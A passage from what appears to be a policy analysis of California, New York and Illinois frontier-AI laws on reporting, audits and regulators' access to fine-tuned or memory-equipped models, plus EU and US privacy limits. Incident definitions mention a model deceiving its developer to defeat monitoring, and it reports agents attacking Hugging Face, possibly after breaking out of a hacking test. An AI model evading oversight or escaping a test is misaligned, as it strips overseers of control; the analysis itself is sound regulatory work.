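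California already had a more objective definition of substantial modification in AB 2013, a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. It counts an update as a substantial modification if the update materially changes how the system functions or performs, and it expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. Under that definition, SB 53 would probably have covered a major memory feature. It might also have covered thousands of customers' fine-tunes, since each can materially change performance at one task. A separate public report on the insurer's version would serve little purpose.

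In example A, a growing store of notes about one user is very unlikely to require a report under any framework. In example B, the developer arguably deploys a modified model when it serves the insurer's version, but it can decide that the modification is not substantial. In example C, nothing the budgeting firm does can create a duty to report, because the duty falls on the frontier developer.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not cover the term "substantially modified". The department must favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify.

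### Internal use and incident reports

One clause covers versions that the public never sees. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

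Internal use can include versions with unusual tools and permissions, such as agents that write the company's own software. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, so a summary might describe adapted instances that no customer has. However, the company decides what to assess, and the state receives only the summary. The insurer's use of its version and a consumer's use of the assistant do not count as internal use by the developer.

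Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Anyone else, such as a customer of the budgeting firm, can submit a report too, but the office does not have to review reports from the public.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

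- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Three of the four items require actual harm. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so this law would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company in a way covered by the last item. That item excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but the exclusion might not apply to agents that broke out of a test of their hacking skills.

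An incident involving an adapted version of a model can be reportable. If a customer used a hosted fine-tune of the developer's model to make a chemical weapon that injured more than 50 people, the developer would have to report it. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. But bad advice from the budgeting assistant, or a letter that wrongly refused a claim, would not be reportable however many people it affected, because the law does not treat either kind of conduct as catastrophic.

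SB 53 also protects frontier developers' staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. This part of the law refers to "foundation models" without the compute threshold. An employee could therefore disclose, with protection, a danger in the smaller model first assumed for example B if the same company had also trained a frontier model. The protection does not cover staff of the insurer or the budgeting firm.

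### What the state can do without a power to test

SB 53 does not give the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or anyone else access to a model. The state receives documents that developers write, and the Attorney General can sue over them. Only large frontier developers are liable for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, but the law provides no civil penalty if they do not.

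The ban on misleading statements could be the Attorney General's best way to reach an adapted version. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If the developer in example B claimed that its safeguards against weapons advice survived fine-tuning when its own tests showed they often failed, the Attorney General could sue over the claim without proving that any particular customer's version was dangerous. A developer that made such a claim reasonably and in good faith would have a defence.

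A lawsuit might also allow the Attorney General to test a model. California's civil discovery rules let one side ask to inspect, test or sample electronic information that the other side holds. The weights and an adapter would probably qualify, so the Attorney General's experts might be able to test the insurer's version if it mattered to the case. The developer could object that the request was too burdensome or would expose trade secrets, and a judge would decide. This process is slow, and it starts only after the Attorney General has enough evidence to sue.

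The Attorney General also has a general power to subpoena documents and tangible things during an investigation. This power can reach the insurer and the budgeting firm as well as the developer, but only if the investigation concerns a law that applies to them. SB 53 does not apply to the insurer or the budgeting firm.

### The verification bodies and the auditor registry

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both concern the people who check AI companies and build up a profession that later laws could use. The final texts, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), give the work to the Government Operations Agency.

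| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency sets up | Criteria for "independent verification organizations", which it can then designate | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Deadline | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Must auditors take part? | No | Yes, before they offer or conduct a covered audit |
| Must AI companies hire an auditor? | No | No |
| What the agency routinely receives | The organisation's yearly report on its methods, governance and funding | The auditor's registration details and working procedure |

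Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework", according to his office. AB 1405 would make it illegal from 2029 for an auditor to conduct a covered audit without registering, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company must have around its AI to comply with state law. Such an audit checks the company's procedures. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to retest its safeguards before opening a fine-tuning service, a covered audit could establish whether it had done so, and the auditor would not need to fine-tune anything.

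SB 813 also allows for something closer to a product test. It defines a verification organisation by its expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, and the agency must consider that expertise "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". A system in operation would include the assistant with its memory switched on, or the insurer's version in use. Organisations don't have to conduct compliance audits to be designated, so one could specialise in testing products. The company would still have to invite it and consent to any access it wanted.

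Earlier drafts were more ambitious. Under one, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, a state commission would have set minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems and models. In the original version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. A developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if the model or application was certified at the time.

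That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would have worked badly for adapted instances. If memory or fine-tuning had changed the behaviour that caused the injury, a certificate for the base model would have been little evidence of whether the developer had been careful. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from the development, modification or use of AI, so a court can consider which version the auditor examined. Because the clause mentions modification and use, it could also help the insurer and the budgeting firm if they had paid for audits.

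The budgeting firm could arrange the most thorough assessment of example C, because it holds the instructions, the tools and the database of notes. It could let a verification organisation run the whole product with invented customers, or examine real notes if privacy law allowed. No California regulator could order that assessment under these two laws. The developer could commission something similar for example A. In example B, the insurer and the developer would both have to cooperate if the assessor wanted to see the adapter as well as the letters it produces.

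Under AB 1405, the auditor reports its results to the company that hired it, not to the state. The report must describe the scope of the audit, its results and any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" that the auditor had. If the agreed scope included the adapted version but the company allowed tests only of its base model, the report would record that limitation. But the law does not require the company to publish the report, and the company can agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the adapted version.

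If someone reports an auditor for misconduct, the agency may obtain the information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the rules. Auditors must keep the documents supporting their results for ten years, so an investigation into a careless audit of the assistant might show the agency how the assistant behaved in the tests. The agency could use this power only against the auditor, and the worst consequence within the law itself is removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority.

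The independence rules may matter more in practice. Auditors cannot check their own work, and nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months can take part in its audit. California-licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead. The rules may shrink the already small pool of qualified evaluators.

The news service MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws while continuing to ask Congress for national rules. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. BSA, a software industry group, objected that national and international AI standards were still developing, and that a separate California system would add fragmentation. Its concern about timing has some merit, since nobody has settled how to test an assistant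 whose memory changes daily. But the agency must take existing standards into account, and it has until 2028 to write its criteria.

The bigger uncertainty is who will hire these auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that the laws were a first step towards future auditing requirements. Illinois already has such a requirement, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies it as the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California's registry may not cover those audits. Its definition refers to compliance with "state law", and auditors have to list the California laws they work under, so a San Francisco developer that commissioned an audit for Illinois could probably use an auditor not registered in California.

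## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

New York and Illinois have each passed a law that copies most of California's SB 53 and adds to it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a state office to receive developers' filings and write rules. Illinois SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

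### Models and developers under the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it, and she signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text, so descriptions written in 2025 often list duties that no longer exist.

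The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes its main definitions from SB 53, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so the law covers a San Francisco company if people use its assistant in Buffalo.

The law also copies SB 53's rule on counting later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold. As in California, the insurer in example B used far too little compute on its hosted fine-tune to be a frontier developer. Many insurers have revenue well above $500 million, so if fine-tuning a frontier model counted as training one, the insurer would have to register, publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, hire an auditor every year.

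The amended law also covers fewer distilled models. Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, to get similar abilities at lower cost. The 2025 bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Now a distilled model is covered only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger model's compute probably doesn't count toward that total, because the law adds up an original training run and later changes to that model, and distillation leaves the larger model unchanged.

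This could matter in example A, the consumer assistant with a year of memory, because companies often serve consumers with smaller, cheaper models. If the assistant ran on a distilled model below the threshold, the developer could add memory to it without having to report on it to New York. The developer would still have to register and publish a framework because of its larger model.

### What the amendments removed

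When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the bill the legislature passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with the amended law.

| Subject | 2025 bill | Amended law |
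|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | Covered only above 10²⁶ operations |
| Tests of changed models | Protocol must describe tests for modification and for combination with other software | No express requirement |
| Officials' access to the safety document | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No express right |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No such duty |
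| Dangerous models | No deployment if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Court orders to stop a breach | Available to the Attorney General | Not provided for |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change to officials' access matters most for oversight. Under the 2025 bill, a developer could hide trade secrets from the public but not from the Attorney General or the state's homeland security division. The amended law uses SB 53's redaction rules instead, so no official has an express right to read the full text, though the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit.

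The testing rule that was dropped would have helped with adapted versions. Developers' protocols would have had to describe how they tested for modification, and so address fine-tuning in some way. The phrase "combined with other software" covers both the memory store in example A and the budgeting firm's product in example C. Officials would have had no express right to the test results, but they could have seen whether the developer had any method.

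The legislature also replaced the 2025 bill's definition of a reportable incident with California's narrower one. The earlier definition included a model acting without a user's request, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under that definition.

As first introduced in the Senate, the RAISE Act had a section on employees' rights and mentioned an "audit report" (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*). Neither was in the version that passed.

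### What the state office can demand

The new office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for the law and that DIGIT's first employee is Mark Gilman, formerly the top lawyer at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. Large developers must share DIGIT's running costs.

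DIGIT will receive these filings:

- a disclosure statement from each large frontier developer, with its names, addresses, owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years
- a summary of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, due within 30 days of the end of each quarter under current DFS guidance, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*
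- reports of critical safety incidents from all frontier developers, normally within 72 hours

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and the Act does not require them to send copies to DIGIT.

DIGIT has no express power to demand further records, question staff, enter premises or test a model. Each large developer must name a contact to receive official inquiries, but the Act does not require the contact to answer them.

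DIGIT might still obtain more through its power to make rules, which no California agency has under SB 53. The Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, and gives as an example requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Since the right to redact applies to documents that developers publish, DIGIT could arguably require a complete copy in confidence, which would restore much of what the amendments removed. Developers would probably reply that the legislature deliberately dropped this duty, and that a power to "consider" requirements doesn't let DIGIT override their redactions. They might also worry about leaks, because the Act's exemption from public records law covers incident and internal-use reports but doesn't mention frameworks.

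A rule could also affect adapted versions directly. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act lets large developers decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. DIGIT may make rules to implement the Act, so it could try to specify that opening a fine-tuning service or adding long-term memory is a substantial modification. A developer could object that the Act leaves this judgement to the developer's framework. A rule that frameworks must address fine-tuning and memory would be easier for the office to defend, because the Act requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each listed subject.

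The disclosure statement gives DIGIT a smaller opportunity. It must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could perhaps add a question about which products give the model memory. However, the contents listed in the Act cover only the company's identity, ownership and contact details.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow a framework. The Attorney General's office announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November 2026. DIGIT can impose penalties itself only for problems with the disclosure statement or unpaid charges. The fine for a missing or false disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, which over a full year would be less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act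 against companies that don't register.

### The testing centre at Binghamton

New York does have a body that will test models. On 10 November 2026 Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders. The center plans to study whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

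The centre has no legal right of access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a potential gap in the programme because the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This seriously limits its study of unreleased models and of versions with their safeguards removed, which the UK's AI Security Institute has obtained by agreement. It matters less for products already on sale, because researchers could build test versions of examples A and B as ordinary customers. They would have to follow the companies' terms of use, and a developer that disliked the tests could close their accounts.

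According to The Paypers, the centre will also work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. If its scientists found that a framework did not mention memory, that finding would give DIGIT technical grounds for a rule requiring frameworks to mention it. The centre could also give the Attorney General evidence that a developer's public claims about its safeguards were misleading.

### Who must have an audit in Illinois

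SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an audit from every frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The threshold is not limited to revenue from Illinois.

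The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A start-up whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would have until about April 2029. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, but the law requires transparency reports and registration a year earlier.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Unlike California's registry law, the Act does not require auditors to register with the state. It also does not limit how often a developer may change auditors.

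The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor then writes a report that:

- describes whether the developer has substantially complied
- explains any material deviations and recommends improvements
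- assesses the company's internal controls in detail
- sets out the method and the nature of the information reviewed

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Either can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the redactions the Act allows. Illinois officials therefore have no express right to the complete report. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers held by officials from the state's freedom of information law, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes get the complete report, for instance from a cooperative developer or through a lawsuit.

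### What the auditor judges

The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes this to mean the requirements on frameworks, but the section also covers transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risks, and it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in a different section, so it falls outside the audit.

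An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have had the auditor assess only whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Representative Daniel Didech introduced that bill and later led SB 315 through the House. SB 315's final wording includes the ban on misleading statements, which gives an auditor some reason to check whether a developer's public claims are true, as well as whether its staff followed procedures.

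The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. If a developer's framework set a high threshold for what counted as dangerous and the developer followed the framework, the auditor would have to report substantial compliance. The auditor could recommend changes only to the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", and the developer could ignore the recommendations.

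### Could the auditor ask for a fine-tune or a product with memory?

The answer depends on what counts as "materials". The Act's list is open-ended, and a model or a test account could be material in the ordinary sense of the word. Generally accepted auditing standards also require auditors to collect enough evidence to support their opinion, and a company's own summary may not be enough.

But the surrounding text suggests that the Act means documents. Its only example is the complete versions of published materials. The security restrictions concern note-taking, copying and removal, and the auditor's report must describe the "information reviewed". Legislators can grant wider access explicitly, as the federal *FRONTIER Act* would by giving verification organisations access to records, staff and "systems".

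The narrower reading is better, so an auditor probably cannot demand an adapted version just to see how it behaves. But the auditor can demand the developer's records on adapted versions if the framework or a public statement covers those versions. For example, if the framework promised new tests before any major feature, the auditor could ask for the tests the developer ran before launching memory, and record a deviation if there were none. If the framework did not mention memory, the auditor could check only whether the developer had described how it decides when a model is substantially modified, and had followed that description.

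Hands-on testing is most justified when a developer makes a claim that its records can't support. If a developer said that fine-tuning did not weaken its protections against biological weapons advice, but had tested only the base model, an auditor could reasonably ask it to fine-tune a test copy on invented data and show the result. The auditor would hardly ever need a real customer's fine-tuned model, because the claim would be about the service in general.

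A developer could refuse to give the auditor access, and the Act names nobody to settle the dispute. But the auditor checks compliance with the section that contains the duty to give access, so it could report an unjustified refusal as a deviation. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty from a developer that fails to have an audit performed as required, and might argue that an audit without the necessary evidence does not meet this requirement.

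### A state office compared with an auditor

DIGIT and an Illinois auditor have almost opposite strengths:

| | New York's DIGIT | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The state | The developer |
| Who pays | All large developers, in shares | The developer under audit |
| Sees the complete framework | Only if it can require this by rule | Yes |
| Sees safety test results | Published and internal-use summaries | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit |
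| May test a model | No express power | No express power |
| Can change what developers must report | Yes, within the Act | No |
| What officials receive | The filings themselves | A redacted report |

The auditor is more likely than DIGIT to discover that a developer never tested its assistant with memory, because the auditor can ask for the test records, while DIGIT may not know they exist. But the developer can choose a different auditor the following year, and an auditor that wants to keep a client may not press hard for evidence that the Act does not clearly entitle it to. DIGIT also hears of incidents within days, while an auditor may arrive months later.

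New York would benefit from Illinois's audits, and Illinois would benefit from a regulator with general rulemaking power like DIGIT's. An auditor could tell DIGIT which questions to ask, and DIGIT could turn an auditor's repeated recommendations into a rule. Illinois's emergency management agency already receives both the audit reports and the developers' filings, but SB 315 gives it no such rulemaking power. Illinois also protects safety staff who report violations of SB 315 to officials, while New York's amended law has no similar protection.

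### The three products under both laws

All three examples again assume a base model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations and a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

In example A, both laws work like SB 53, so the developer decides whether launching the memory feature requires a new public report. An Illinois auditor could check how the developer made that decision and read the assessment behind it, but would not need the user's conversations.

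In example B, neither state would routinely learn that the insurer's version existed, though an auditor might come across it. If the developer promised in its framework to screen every customer's fine-tune for harmful responses, the auditor could ask for a sample of the screening results, which might include the insurer's. If the service logs only whether each model is deployable, as Microsoft's does, the sample would show that the screening took place but little about how the model behaves. DFS might also contact the insurer, because it supervises insurance in New York and could probably ask about a tool that drafts claims letters. That inquiry would concern the treatment of policyholders, not catastrophic risk, which is DIGIT's subject.

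In example C, the budgeting firm trained no model and so has no duties under either law. A clause in both laws looks wider because it penalises "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have a duty to file a statement, so the firm should not face this penalty. An auditor could still see part of what the developer knows about such products. If the developer's framework relies on monitoring API traffic for misuse, the auditor could check that the monitoring works as described. The auditor would not have access to the firm's instructions or its notes on customers.

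### Criticism and replies

Industry's main complaint about New York's law is that it adds another state standard. According to a Mondaq article, its 72-hour reporting deadline differs from California's 15 days, and the law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal standard. When Hochul signed the law, however, she said that building on California's framework created a "unified benchmark", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Her claim has some merit, since the two laws' definitions are nearly identical and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's too.

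Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country and said it prepared the way for more legislation. He was also defending a compromise in which he had lost the ban on dangerous models and most of the penalties. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul has since said she will look for ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, and has raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch".

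MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted independent audits in the California and New York laws but got them only in Illinois. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, called the Illinois requirement "an impossible compliance burden" and objected that standards for such audits were missing, according to the blog AnIntent. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions lists TechNet, another industry group, as an opponent and OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters, but treats these positions as unconfirmed.

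NetChoice is right about the standards, because the Act tells auditors to follow generally accepted ones and nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI. MultiState answers that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise. California's criteria for verification organisations may come too late for the first round, since they are due the day the Illinois audits begin. The burden seems lighter than "impossible", at least for companies of this size, because the auditor mostly checks documents the law already requires.

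Illinois has also tried to address complaints about conflicting rules. Its emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state Act, but only if those rules require equivalent incident reporting, risk management and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. No current federal law would qualify. New York offers a similar option for incident reporting only. Virginia may be the next state to take up audits, since a new law there directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

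## Privacy and search law: can a regulator demand a real user's version?

A regulator can test a base model without opening anyone's records, but a live instance contains data about real people or businesses. The consumer assistant's year of memory (example A) and the budgeting firm's notes on its customers (example C) are personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Testing the insurer's hosted fine-tune (example B) could reveal policyholders' details and the insurer's secrets, such as how much it usually offers to settle a claim.

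Most limits on regulators' demands for a real user's data come from older laws on data protection, secrecy and searches. The EU's AI Act expressly leaves data protection law in force.

### The legal grounds the EU requires

If the European Commission obtained the assistant in example A, including its stored memory of the user, both the developer and the Commission would be processing her data, and each would need a legal ground. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the developer, and Regulation 2018/1725 sets similar rules for EU institutions. Both laws came up in the General Court's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), a competition case about a demand for internal documents.

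The GDPR lets a company process personal data when it must do so to comply with a legal obligation. The court held that a Commission decision demanding documents creates such an obligation. By the same reasoning, a lawful decision under Article 92 could give the developer a legal basis for handing over a live instance. A simple request about a product under Article 75a probably could not, because the company is free to ignore it, so a developer that volunteered a user's notes in reply would probably need another legal basis.

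Regulation 2018/1725 lets the Commission process personal data when necessary to perform a task in the public interest or exercise its official authority. The Commission's authority to test models is limited to what Article 92 allows, so if "system state" in the implementing regulation does not include users' stored notes, the Commission could not rely on Article 92 to collect them.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The Commission may use it for reasons of substantial public interest, but only under an EU law that is proportionate and provides specific safeguards. A year of conversations would almost certainly include sensitive data. Even meal plans can reveal an illness or a religion, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information revealing such facts indirectly can count as sensitive.

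The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications. Any interference must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest and be proportionate. If several measures would achieve the aim, the authority must choose the least onerous one.

### Meta's million documents

In March 2019 the Commission sent Facebook, now called Meta, more than 100 questions about its business. Facebook chose its own search terms to find relevant documents, and its outside lawyers then checked the results. According to lecture slides by Alessi (2026), the search in *T-451/20* produced only a handful of documents, when the Commission had expected many more.

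The Commission then chose some of the search terms itself. In November 2019 it demanded documents going back to January 2013 from the files of 58 people. After Facebook objected, the Commission replaced this in May 2020 with a narrower demand covering three people, and threatened a penalty of €8 million a day. The search terms still included common phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Facebook sued, but handed over almost a million documents while its request to suspend the demand was pending. One of its lawyers said the files included employees' medical information, personal finances and details about their families, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta loses court case over EU antitrust documents request*.

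In October 2020 the president of the General Court partly suspended the Commission's demand for Facebook's documents. The suspension covered documents that were unrelated to Facebook's business and contained sensitive personal data, and it applied until the Commission set up a virtual data room for them. Facebook would identify these documents and send them separately. A few Commission investigators would read them with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present, and the lawyers could object before any document went into the case file. Facebook could remove people's names, but the Commission could ask for the full version if the investigation needed it.

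The General Court dismissed Meta's case in May 2023. It held that a demand is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when making it, that the information would help show whether the suspected breach took place. A demand can therefore be lawful even if many of the documents turn out to be irrelevant. The court also treated the cut from 58 people to three as evidence that the Commission had weighed privacy against the needs of its investigation.

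Meta had proposed two less intrusive methods. Its lawyers could have decided which documents were relevant, or the Commission could have sought the consent of the people concerned. The court rejected the first because the Commission could not have checked what the lawyers left out. It rejected the second because neither data protection law requires consent when another legal ground applies.

The judges also read "sensitive data" fairly narrowly. They found none in an email about the sender's trouble with adolescent children, or in an employee's self-assessment that mentioned a wish to travel more. On this reading, the emails that the user in example A drafted to her brother might not qualify for a data room, however private she considered them.

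Meta appealed to the Court of Justice. According to a notice on EUR-Lex, it argued that the search terms were bound to capture mostly irrelevant documents and that the Commission should have provided safeguards equivalent to those for inspections. Crofts (2025) reported in *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands* that, at the hearing in November 2025, Meta accused the investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish".

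In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the court, proposed that it dismiss the appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). He also accepted that the Commission did not need a data room to read documents that mix personal data with other information, because the documents at issue contained no sensitive data. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were beginning their deliberations when he gave it.

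### What the Meta case means for a user's memory

The case helps the Commission considerably, because if the appeal fails, the Commission could argue that it needs neither the user's consent nor proof that each note in her memory is relevant.

The Commission had no substitute for Meta's documents, because it could not have learned what Meta's managers planned from emails it wrote itself. With an AI assistant, however, a regulator can often answer its question by using a test account with invented conversations. A regulator that demands a real user's version would therefore find it much harder to satisfy the duty to choose the least onerous measure.

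The people affected also differ. The documents came from three senior Meta employees whose work was related to the investigation, and Meta's lawyers could defend the company's interests in the data room. The user in example A only used a product, and the developer's lawyers might not defend her privacy if doing so conflicted with the company's interests. She could complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, but only if she knew that the Commission had used her data.

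A data room would also need changes, because it protected people by letting officials set aside irrelevant documents. An assistant may draw on any part of its memory when it answers, so removing irrelevant notes could change the result. The Commission could limit the intrusion by questioning the assistant on the developer's own systems and recording only the answers it needed. The implementing regulation allows for this. Its first recital, on EUR-Lex, gives proportionality as one reason the Commission must specify the conditions of access.

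### Article 78 and customers' secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* protects the trade secrets and intellectual property of any "natural or legal person", so in example B it covers the insurer as well as the developer that receives the demand. According to a summary in *Article 78 confidentiality*, authorities may request only the data they need, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it.

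This rule mainly controls what happens after a company hands over a secret. The developer could not refuse an otherwise lawful decision merely because the adapter contained the insurer's secrets or because it had promised the insurer privacy. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a similar pattern across the Act, where more sensitive information goes to smaller audiences under confidentiality.

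The insurer might still worry about the outside experts who run evaluations for the Commission, since some may also work for its competitors. Article 78 binds them too. EU competition cases use a further safeguard, the confidentiality ring, which restricts sensitive evidence to a small group of people (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The Commission could also withhold the insurer's examples from the evaluators and give them only the working version. Some risk would remain, because a fine-tuned model might reproduce a claims letter in its answers.

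### The Stored Communications Act in the United States

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The main federal limit on handing users' messages to the government is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for early email and remote computing services. It generally prohibits companies that offer these services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications to anyone, including government agencies. Exceptions include the user's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and a valid legal demand.

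The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of service, and an AI chatbot fits neither perfectly. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, as an email provider does, but someone who chats with an assistant is arguably writing to the company itself. In the early 2000s, federal trial courts held that Amazon and the airline JetBlue did not become providers of such a service merely by receiving information from customers online. Even if a chatbot did count, its developer might be the intended recipient of the messages, and the Act lets a recipient consent to their disclosure.

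A remote computing service stores or processes data for its customers, a description that fits an AI product better. The Act also protects material that the service creates by processing what the customer sends, so it could cover the notes and summaries in a memory state. But the protection applies only if the company holds the contents solely to provide storage or processing, and has no authority to access them for other services. If a consumer product's terms let the developer use conversations for other purposes, such as training new models, a court might find that those conversations fall outside the Act.

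Business customers often have stricter terms, so the Act could protect the insurer's claims letters more securely than the user's year of conversations. The Act probably also covers the budgeting firm's data on the developer's servers, but it is less likely to cover the firm's own database of notes, because a budgeting firm does not ordinarily sell storage or computing to the public. Whether the insurer's adapter counts as the "contents" of the letters used to train it is an open question.

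Where the Act applies, the government must use specific procedures to get contents. The Act's text lets an agency use an administrative subpoena to get some contents if it notifies the customer, though it can sometimes delay the notice. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. Warrants under the Act are for criminal investigations, so a civil regulator such as the FTC cannot use them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, raised this problem with Congress in 2013.

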